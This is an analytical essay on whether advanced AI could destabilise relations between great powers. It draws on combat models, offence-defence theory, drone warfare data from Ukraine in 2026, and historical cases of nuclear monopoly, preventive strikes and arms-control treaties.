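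If a force of 2 fights a force of 1 of equal quality until the smaller one is gone, the larger has √(2² − 1²), or about 1.73, left. That is a loss of about 13 per cent. At ten to one, it would lose about 0.5 per cent. Numbers count for more than quality in this model because the equation squares only the numbers, so a force half the size of its enemy needs units four times as effective to fight it to a draw.

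In the growth example, one country's output was six times the other's by year 30. If their armies also differed in size by six to one and were equally good, the larger would win and lose less than 2 per cent of its forces. It would probably have better weapons as well. Shulman says the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War killed hundreds of enemy soldiers or more for each one it lost, largely because it had guided weapons. AI could also remove the limit that population sets on army size, since autonomous drones don't each need an operator.

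But the square law applies only if the larger force can use all its firepower at once. In a mountain pass where only equal numbers can fight at one time, each side loses about one unit for every unit it destroys, so a force of 2 would have only 1 left after fighting a force of 1. A smaller army can also try to fight its enemy one part at a time. If a force of 2 is split into equal halves, a force of 1.41 is enough to destroy one half and then the other. It is also harder to concentrate fire on dispersed and hidden units. The model leaves out retreat, reinforcements and the chance to learn from early defeats.

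Fearon thinks the advantage of having new military technology first is easy to overstate. AGI might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but a country would still have to build factories, train its forces and settle thousands of small disputes about how to use the drones. The first countries to exploit new drones have gained or held territory, but he considers this advantage normal in the history of weapons and far less important than the nuclear revolution. His argument is weaker if robots run the factories and operate the weapons, since much of the delay he describes comes from people.

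Superior technology doesn't guarantee political control either. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had far better weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. Those wars show how hard it is to govern a hostile country, though they are weaker evidence about whether a great power could destroy another's army, navy and industry.

A surprise attack could matter most where one side's forces are already exposed. American bases and ships in the western Pacific are vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and better targeting could help China disable them at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon thinks the United States could protect its conventional missiles as nuclear powers protect theirs, by putting them on submarines, trucks and bombers, but this would take time. Cyberattacks, unlike better targeting, might make commanders hesitate to begin a complicated operation,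 because they would be less confident in it if they didn't know whether an enemy had penetrated their systems. This would discourage war only if both sides had the same doubts.

A nuclear power would have more reason to threaten nuclear use as its army collapsed, so conventional strength against it would be most useful in conflicts over territory it does not consider vital.

### When leaders are wrong about disarmament

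A government that wrongly believed it could disarm its rival would have the same motive to attack as one that was right. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubts that the president would simply accept this. But leaders might trust the system more if it had often been right before, even though its record on questions that people could check would be weak evidence about a first strike that nobody could rehearse.

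Fear of a disarming strike could change the defender's behaviour long before such a strike became possible. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrent to build more weapons and rely more on launching at the first warning. They might also let junior officers order a launch, or communicate less with their forces to avoid interception. These steps would make a disarming strike harder but an accidental war more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress also affect the risks governments will take when adding AI to their nuclear systems. A government that thought it was falling behind might install software it had not tested properly.

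Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack, because even a modest improvement in first-strike weapons could then add to the pressure to go first. Making nuclear forces harder to destroy would reduce that pressure, but neither side would learn from it what the other could do. Rivals would probably notice thousands of new interceptors or a network of ocean sensors, but they might not detect software that made better use of images the other side already had. A government without such software would find it hard to prove that it had none.

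## Observed conflict: does AI favour the attacker or the defender?

Russia and Ukraine have fought with drones for almost five years, and some of those drones now use AI, so their war provides data on how AI affects the offence–defence balance. Nobody has fought a war with the disarming weapons that strategists argue about. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defences, the balance is three to one in the defender's favour. Each kind of attack has its own balance, so defence could be strong on land but weak in computer networks.

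In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the danger of a rivalry depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether governments can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. These two factors combine to give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states arm for attack | Arming worries rivals, but all can be fairly safe at once |
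| Offensive and defensive arms look different | Aggression can pay, but preparing for it gives warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought the top right case came closest to most periods of history, because fortifications usually make attacking harder than defending, but armies and mobile guns can be used for both. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left case, largely because leaders misjudged their own weapons. He argued that if leaders had understood the technology, France and Germany could both have secured themselves with strong defences, and nobody would have gained by striking first.

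### Why more weapons can favour attack and then defence

AI could let both sides field far more drones and find far more flaws in software. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that equal increases on both sides often help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their model of an invasion shows why. Suppose a border has ten points where an army could cross, each with room for one division. The attacker loses two units of strength for every one it destroys. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates on as many points as it can fill.

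| Divisions on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Divisions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

When both sides gain troops, the attacker benefits at first because it can push through thinly held places. It loses this advantage once the defender has enough troops to hold every place well. In 1940, Germany exploited the fact that France had not extended its fortified Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

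The same pattern can occur in software. A zero day is a flaw that the makers and users of a program don't know about, so an attacker who finds one can use it until they do. As an illustration, suppose each side finds any given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is how hard it searches. If defenders fix everything they find, the chance that only the attacker finds the flaw is

(1 − e^(−x)) × e^(−x)

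This is 0.09 when x is 0.1. It peaks at 0.25 when x is 0.69 and each side finds half of all flaws, then falls to 0.05 when x is 3. Better tools on both sides therefore make the defender less safe until it finds about half the flaws, and safer after that.

Slow repairs can remove the second half of this pattern. The table gives the chance that the attacker finds a flaw before the defender has fixed it.

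| Share of the flaws it finds that the defender fixes in time | x = 0.1 | x = 0.69 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 80 per cent | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Half | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

If defenders find flaws but fix only half or fewer of them in time, better tools never make them safer. The number of flaws also matters because an attacker may need only one. In a system with 100 flaws, x = 3 still gives the attacker a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that defenders miss, even if defenders fix everything they find. Reducing that chance below 10 per cent would take an x of about 7.

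### What would settle the question in computer networks

Attackers have the advantage when they and defenders seldom find the same flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders found, so the defenders' searching did little to protect anyone. A 2017 RAND study supported his argument, though not conclusively. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, his conclusion holds when both sides find only a small share of the flaws, but not once defenders find most of them.

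AI could also make attackers and defenders search for software flaws in more similar ways. If they use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. But programmers add new flaws with new code, so defenders must find and fix old ones faster than new ones appear.

In a shorter essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which machines found, exploited and patched flaws without human help. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who expects AI eventually to find and patch every flaw in a given piece of software. But they warn that attackers might benefit most before then.

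The UK's AI Security Institute runs tests in which an AI tries to break into a simulated network. Such tests measure only the attacker's progress. A model that gets further in them could make real networks more or less safe, depending on whether defenders also use it and how quickly they install security updates. A power grid that can't shut down for an update may stay exposed to a flaw that its software supplier fixed months ago.

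### The front line in Ukraine

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the defender has the advantage on land. Russia took about 700 square kilometres of Ukraine in November 2025, according to Mediafax's *Rusia a făcut „cel mai mare avans din ultimul an” în noiembrie*, but its net gain in November 2026 was just under 20 square kilometres. Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November* gives an average of 10.5 square kilometres a month since May 2026, compared with hundreds a month in 2024 and 2025. All these figures come from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation that maps the front.

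The net change was small despite heavy fighting. Russian troops entered or consolidated positions in about 232 square kilometres in November 2026, and Ukrainian troops cleared or retook about 214, according to Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff counted 68,104 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded that month, its highest monthly figure of the war. That is about 3,400 for each square kilometre of net Russian gain.

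This ratio is a poor measure of how hard attacking has become, because dividing almost any casualty figure by a net gain close to zero gives an enormous number. By the same count, Russia lost 290 soldiers for each square kilometre its troops entered. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified Ukraine's figures. But a NATO official quoted in Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026) also put Russian losses at about 50,000 a month since September. He estimated that Russia had lost 455,000 soldiers in 2026 and recruited 415,000.

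Heavy losses can reflect a government's choices as well as its enemy's weapons. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* warns against using deaths in conflict to measure the balance. The NATO official said Moscow was accepting higher losses for smaller gains, which would raise the casualty figures even if the weapons stayed the same.

Drones account for most of these casualties. They caused 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian casualties (killed or seriously wounded) that Ukraine counted in September 2026, or about 70 per cent, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Drones can now quickly find and hit anything that moves, up to 20 kilometres from the front. Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults, although it tried more armoured attacks in November. Drones also supply 86 per cent of the targeting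 data available to Ukrainian commanders, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

Drones are also cheap. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that killing or wounding a Russian soldier cost his units an average of $1,050 in autumn 2026, and $859 in November. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports that the force flew 435,700 strike missions and hit 188,145 targets, or about 2.3 missions per hit. The force lost 82 soldiers. These figures are the force's own claims, checked against video. Ukrainian units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to record every success.

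Drones sometimes help the attacker. Defenders can hide more easily than attackers while they stay still, but they need food, ammunition and replacements. In the summer of 2025, the Institute for the Study of War described Russian drones attacking the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops around Pokrovsk, which allowed Russia to advance quickly after months of slow assaults. Russia's shortage of trained recruits may also explain part of its slower advance in 2026.

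### What AI added to cheap drones

Cheap drones changed the war before AI guidance became common. Ukraine bought its first 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, roughly one in 200 of the about two million drones it produced that year. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still treated swarms of cooperating drones as needing more development and testing.

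AI's clearest contribution so far is guiding drones in the last part of their flight. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but software that has locked on to a target can finish the attack without that link. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) summarises research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. According to CSIS, this guidance raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One or two drones can then achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine, and the guidance module costs only $50 to $100.

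Suppose a drone costs $500. If 15 per cent hit their targets, each hit costs about $3,300. A $75 module that raises the hit rate to 75 per cent cuts this to about $770. These hit rates come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the modules, but the saving would be large even if the hit rate rose by half as much.

AI guidance spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to longer-range drones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. Ukraine can send hundreds of its Hornet drones towards an area more than 100 miles away, where their software searches for Russian military vehicles, a weapons expert explains in Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026). The Hornets attack supply lines, much as Russian drones did near Pokrovsk. Russia's advance slowed around the time the Hornets arrived, but Russia was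 also having trouble recruiting, and Ukraine had changed its tactics in other ways. Without data on which drones carried AI, nobody can calculate how much of the slowdown AI caused.

AI also helps the defender find drones. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, recognises them by sound up to 4.8 kilometres away and reports them within 12 seconds. Each station costs about $500, and CSIS puts the false alarm rate at 1.6 per cent.

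CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons in regular use. In 2026, President Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a position using only drones and ground robots, but people had steered the robots in a similar operation in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) covers an unconfirmed claim that drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects drones to need human operators for some time, because a drone that makes a mistake on a long flight could attack friendly troops or civilians.

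The AI in these weapons is also modest. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes companies training small models on small datasets, so the models can run on cheap chips and engineers can update them quickly. A country does not need the world's best AI to copy this. The war therefore shows how widely available AI affects a battle between armies with similar technology, but it is much weaker evidence about what a country with AGI could do to one without it.

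### Interception and adaptation

Ukraine now stops most of the drones Russia sends, though the rate depends on the type. It reported intercepting 91 per cent of Lancet and Molniya drones near the front (7,225 of 7,947) during one week in late October and early November 2026. A basic Molniya costs about $1,500 and a Lancet up to $68,000, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). The Ukrainian figures don't include how its forces stopped each drone, so we can't tell from them whether the defence cost less than the attack.

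Russia has responded by making its long-range drones faster. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 89 per cent of conventional Shahed attack drones that month but only 66 per cent of jet-powered ones. In the last full week of November, it stopped 77 per cent of jet-powered drones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Jet-powered drones made up nearly 60 per cent of those launched that week and about four-fifths of those that got through.

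*Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (UA.News, 2026) reports that crews told the BBC some Shaheds had become too fast for their interceptor drones. Fighter aircraft play a key role against the jet-powered drones, and Ukraine is testing faster interceptors. It is also badly short of the Patriot missiles it needs to stop ballistic missiles. Ukraine's defence therefore works best against the cheapest and slowest weapons, and each improvement gives Russia more reason to use other weapons.

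Garfinkel and Dafoe think that as both sides expand their forces, the advantage might eventually shift to the defender against drone swarms, but probably not against missiles. If a defence always stops 90 per cent of incoming missiles, one gets through when the attacker fires ten, and a hundred get through when it fires a thousand. The larger attack does more damage even though the defender has expanded its forces to match.

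### What defensive stability would require

Defensive stability between the United States and China would require defences strong enough to defeat an attack, and each side's leaders would have to know this before deciding whether to attack. Ukraine's defences have held in 2026, but they did not prevent the invasion in 2022. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often begin when an aggressor thinks it has found a way to win quickly, and says that Vladimir Putin may have expected a victory almost as easy as his seizure of Crimea.

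The protection would also have to work wherever an attack could be decisive. A government gains little from an impregnable border if its rival can disable its power grid or find all its submarines. It would also have to last while AI changed the weapons on both sides, including any period when better tools helped attackers more than defenders.

Shifting the advantage partway from attack to defence might not help. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they need few arms to deter attacks. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large armies to deter each other and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less damaging. That last result is hard to apply to nuclear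 powers, because their shortest war could also be their most destructive.

### Proposals for strengthening defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest prioritising AI applications that favour defence. Developers could let the makers of widely used software use a new model to search for flaws before anyone else had access to it. In the illustration above, the attacker's best chance falls from 0.25 to about 0.11 if the defender always searches three times as hard. A head start would also let defenders get past the dangerous middle stage before attackers had similar tools.

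Great powers have mixed motives about reporting software flaws, because a government that reports a flaw can no longer use it in an attack. Stuxnet, the program that the United States and Israel used to attack Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, exploited four zero days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in Windows. Tools that find flaws can also be used for either attack or defence, so a rival that learns of a large defensive programme may suspect that it is preparation for an attack. In Jervis's terms, even if defence had the advantage in computer networks, governments would still be unable to tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

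Stronger infrastructure causes less suspicion because spare transformers, backup power and manual controls protect a country without helping it attack another. RAND researchers who treat resilience as a source of national advantage want companies, local governments and individuals to act as well as national governments. They compare this effort to civil defence and to preparations for terrorism after 2001. Players in one of the exercises run by Predd and colleagues also made stronger infrastructure one of three priorities before a crisis. These measures help against accidents and criminals as well as foreign states, so they are worthwhile even if no great power ever attacks. But they take a long time to put in place, and a government that waits for clear signs of danger may start too late.

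In RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, Frelinger and Mueller draw on the changes that made the superpowers' nuclear rivalry more stable during the Cold War. Jervis describes one such change, in which governments replaced vulnerable bombers and missiles partly because they realised that these weapons tempted both sides to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry similarly hard to disable, and to develop military defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Washington could then tolerate some Chinese advances without attacking, and would keep more options open for later.

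This plan doesn't depend on knowing when AGI will arrive or who will build it first, and it avoids the hair-trigger sabotage of MAIM. But it relies on countermeasures keeping up with the weapons. If a rival made a century of research progress in a year, American engineers would need AI of similar quality to respond in time, so surviving the race might still require staying near the front of it. The plan also relies on other policies to address the danger of losing control of AI.

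Rideout could also frighten a weaker rival. A country that falls behind may see its ability to sabotage the leader's data centres as its last protection against domination. Making those data centres safe would remove that option without replacing it. Rideout would therefore be more reassuring if both countries adopted it and neither expected to pull far ahead.

### When defence threatens a rival's deterrent

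Missile defence raises the same problem in a more dangerous form. Jervis pointed out that a state able to protect its own cities could threaten its rival without fearing retaliation, so defending cities has an offensive effect even if the state wants only safety. This was one reason some supporters of arms control opposed missile defences for cities but accepted them around missile fields, where they protected the ability to retaliate.

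An imperfect missile defence can help a country that strikes first, because fewer enemy warheads are left to intercept. Ukraine claims to stop 91 per cent of drones at the front. A missile defence with the same interception rate would still let 18 warheads through if a single submarine fired 200. But if only ten warheads survived a first strike, it would have a 39 per cent chance of stopping them all. With a 99 per cent interception rate, the chance would be 90 per cent. A rival that saw such a defence being built would have reason to add more missiles or prepare to launch them sooner.

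Governments could reduce this fear through their choice of which targets to protect and which defences to use. Short-range defences around power stations, data centres and missile fields would leave cities exposed to retaliation. Interceptor drones can't stop a ballistic missile, so a country could buy them in large numbers without weakening its rival's second-strike capability. But they could still protect an advancing army from enemy drones, so a neighbour worried about invasion would have to watch where the country deployed them.

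## What past power shifts and arms agreements show

Great powers have fought each other directly about twice a century over the last few hundred years, most recently in Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought until 1953. If the chance of such a war were a constant 2 per cent a year, which matches that record, the chance of none in the 73 years since would be about 23 per cent (0.98^73), so the long peace could be luck.

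The 73 years without a great-power war are easier to explain if the risk has fallen. At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of such a long peace would be 69 per cent, three times the chance at the higher rate. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now put about 75 per cent on the lower one, which implies a 15 per cent chance of a great-power war in the next 20 years. Someone who was first 80 per cent sure of the higher rate would put the chance of war over the same period at about 23 per cent.

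The political scientist Bear Braumoeller said in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* that it would take about 150 years without a war on the scale of the two world wars to be confident that the underlying rate had changed. The simple model gives a similar answer, since a constant 2 per cent annual risk has just under a 5 per cent chance of producing 150 years without such a war. Braumoeller told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that countries started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but that he found no downward trend in the frequency or deadliness of war over 200 years. Deaths in war follow a power law, so most wars are small and a few are enormous. A researcher interviewed by Nautilus also found no clear break in the data, and said that replaying the statistics of the past 200 years would produce peaceful periods at least as long as the current one.

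Great-power wars are too rare for these tests to rule out a real change. Nuclear weapons could plausibly explain one, although nuclear-armed states have fought each other, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999. A long-run average is also a poor guide to years when AI might shift power abruptly.

In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. Joseph Nye, another political scientist, objected that it isn't clear what counts as a case. For example, Britain let Prussia create a powerful German empire in the nineteenth century without fighting it, then fought Germany in 1914. Reclassifying three of the 12 wars as peaceful cases would lower the share that ended in war from 75 to 56 per cent. Both of Allison's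 cases since 1945 have been peaceful, but two cases are far too few to establish a new rule.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. American officials expected the Soviet Union to build its own eventually. That made the United States the declining state in the bargaining model, with a reason to attack while it was still ahead.

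Some senior officers wanted to do so. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes how a board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini recommended widening the definition of aggression so that American forces could strike an enemy before it attacked. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider the change. He never adopted it, and later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

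The most public calls for preventive war came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force removed him from his post.

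One reason for restraint was that the bombs might not have won the war. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the United States had fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a military study, concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but might unite the population and increase its will to fight. The 1947 arsenal could not have hit even a third of those cities. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Even in 1950, *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper by American officials, credited the country's atomic weapons only with opening "the road to victory in a long war".

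American leaders also expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. According to American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago*, experts had predicted a Soviet bomb around 1952. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. This overconfidence may have helped keep the peace, because leaders feel less pressure to use an advantage when they expect it to last.

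Moral and political objections also mattered. *NSC 68* held that the United States could go to war only in response to aggression so clear that the overwhelming majority of Americans would support fighting. Truman seems to have seen the bomb mainly as a deterrent. When officials told him about new, more powerful designs, he said that if Stalin could see one explode there would be no question of another war, according to a diary quoted by CrimeReads.

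We can't tell which of these reasons was decisive, because they all favored restraint. Truman never had the option of an attack that was certain to succeed. The monopoly is therefore good evidence that a government can hold a frightening new weapon alone for four years without gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but much weaker evidence about what a government would do with such an advantage. The monopoly didn't even bring much influence. Secretary of State James Byrnes became more willing to share control of atomic energy when he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

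The historian Niall Ferguson compares the present to the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that rivals would need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos, its model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, fears that China might act before the United States could exploit such a lead. He thinks Beijing could seize control of Taiwan's chip industry without an invasion, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports. But the Soviet Union was in a weaker position in 1946 than China is now, since it had no nuclear weapons, and it chose to catch up instead of attacking.

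AI could remove one of the limits that restrained the United States. Bombs needed scarce materials, and workers had to build each one. AI models are quick to copy, so a country with enough chips might go from a first success to large-scale use in weeks. But a long monopoly is less likely with AI, because private companies own the leading models and want to sell access to them, whereas the American government owned every bomb.

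### Preventive attacks made and abandoned

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981, before it began operating. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the raid but imposed no sanctions.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists. The United States joined the attack, using bombs designed to reach deeply buried targets such as the enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after 12 days. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again in 2026.

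China's nuclear programme was a more dangerous target. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that President Kennedy's officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan. According to one adviser, Kennedy wished that "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. His administration wanted Soviet help, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused.

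In 1963 Robert Johnson, a China specialist at the State Department, concluded that a nuclear-armed China would remain cautious and would not change the balance of power in East Asia. He ruled out an American attack except in response to major Chinese aggression, according to a National Security Archive summary. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China. He also thought Johnson had underrated how much destroying China's programme would discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons.

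On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers tentatively decided against an unprovoked American strike on China's nuclear program, though they agreed to explore joint action with Moscow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Johnson wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War, and he faced an election in November. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. In August 1969, during fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear forces but never did. Burr and Richelson leave open whether the threat was serious.

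Like Iraq and Iran when Israel attacked them, China had no nuclear weapons in early 1964, so this alone can't explain why the United States didn't attack it. The harm a wider war could do probably mattered more. Iraq had little ability to hit back, and by 2025 Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah. China had a huge army next to Vietnam and Korea, and Washington couldn't be sure how Moscow would react. Israeli leaders also saw an Iraqi or Iranian bomb as a threat to their country's survival, whereas President Johnson came to think the United States could tolerate a Chinese one.

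Attackers also need to know what to hit. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. A strike planned on that assumption might have missed the most important facilities. A government planning to bomb a rival's AI programme could make a similar mistake, because satellite images show little about algorithms.

The attacks that went ahead delayed nuclear programmes less than their planners hoped. After the Osirak raid, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium, which lasted until the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Some scholars think the raid made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb. After the June 2025 strikes on Iran, American estimates of the delay to its programme ranged from a few months to about two years, and international inspectors could not account for its stock of highly enriched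 uranium.

An AI project would be even harder to destroy by bombing, since engineers can copy a trained model to another site in advance. But a country that has lost most of its advanced chips can't replace them quickly, so an attack could still cause a long delay if the project needed enormous computing power.

No state in these cases bombed the nuclear programme of a country that already had nuclear weapons. This suggests that the United States and China would be very reluctant to bomb each other's data centres. The cases are less reassuring about sabotage, because a cyberattack comes much closer than an air strike to the anonymity that Kennedy wanted.

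### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment that no country could veto.

The order of the steps favoured the United States. The authority would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities, and the Americans would give up their bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained to Truman that the Soviets could bargain only with American ignorance of their scientific progress and uranium supplies. Under the plan, they would have to reveal both before the United States gave up anything comparable. Washington could then have abandoned the process with little loss.

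The Soviet Union reversed the order in its own proposal. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish its own violators. The United States would have disarmed without any reliable way to know whether the Soviets were building a bomb. Because only the United States had atomic weapons, almost any sequence would have left one side or the other exposed.

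Inspection caused an even deeper problem. To be sure the Soviet Union had no secret bomb project, inspectors would have needed access to much of the country. But the United States could also have used their reports to choose bombing targets, and Stalin did not want foreigners in Soviet territory anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have told Washington enough without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. The loss of the veto, which Baruch made his central issue, probably mattered less, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond with force whatever the Security Council's rules.

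The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended its chances. Better diplomacy probably would not have saved it, because Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and many American officials wanted to keep theirs. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet proposal, said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

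An earlier American draft, written partly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, dealt with the danger of a breakdown more fairly by proposing to spread the authority's reactors and plants among several countries, so that no state would gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory. But the draft also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, which never worked as hoped. An AI treaty that relied on untested monitoring devices would run a similar risk.

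Governments took these radical proposals seriously because a world war had just ended and they had seen the destruction of Hiroshima. There may be no such clear warning before AI becomes decisive. An equivalent authority for AI would also have to take over part of an industry that already serves huge numbers of customers, whereas in 1946 governments controlled atomic energy and it had almost no commercial use.

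### Three treaties that took effect

Rival powers agreed to limit other weapons both before and after the atomic bomb was developed. Three of the treaties differed greatly in how easily members could detect cheating.

| Treaty | Main terms | Checking | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Limits on battleships and aircraft carriers; Japan could have three-fifths of the American or British tonnage | No inspections | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 |
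| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each for the United States and the Soviet Union, later cut to one site with up to 100 interceptors | Satellites and other national surveillance, which neither side could obstruct | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A ban on developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons | No inspections; members can complain to the UN Security Council | Still in force, though the Soviet Union secretly violated it |

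The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped a race to build battleships. It worked without inspectors because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Competition moved to cruisers, since the treaty limited their size but not their number, and Japan built some that exceeded the weight limit. A treaty that capped only the largest AI training runs could likewise push competition into better algorithms or into running more copies of existing models.

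Japan accepted the smaller share in 1922 but came to resent it. By 1934 its leaders wanted equality and expected to do better without the treaty, so they withdrew, as its terms allowed. Any AI agreement that fixed the relative positions of the United States and China could lose support in the same way if the weaker side began to catch up.

The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. It kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to retaliation, so neither had to build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could safely argue for six years because a single radar did not threaten its ability to retaliate. A secret AI project might produce a dangerous system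 in far less time.

Both superpowers already had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other when they signed. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, extra nuclear weapons add little once a country has a secure second-strike capability, but there is no obvious point at which further gains in AI capability stop being useful. In Ferguson's account, the Soviets weren't ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons until they had caught up. He argues that China should negotiate now, while it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But Stalin was also vulnerable in 1946, and he preferred an arms race to negotiation.

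The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent for AI, because the same laboratories and skills can produce a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three original sponsors, but in the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly worked on biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

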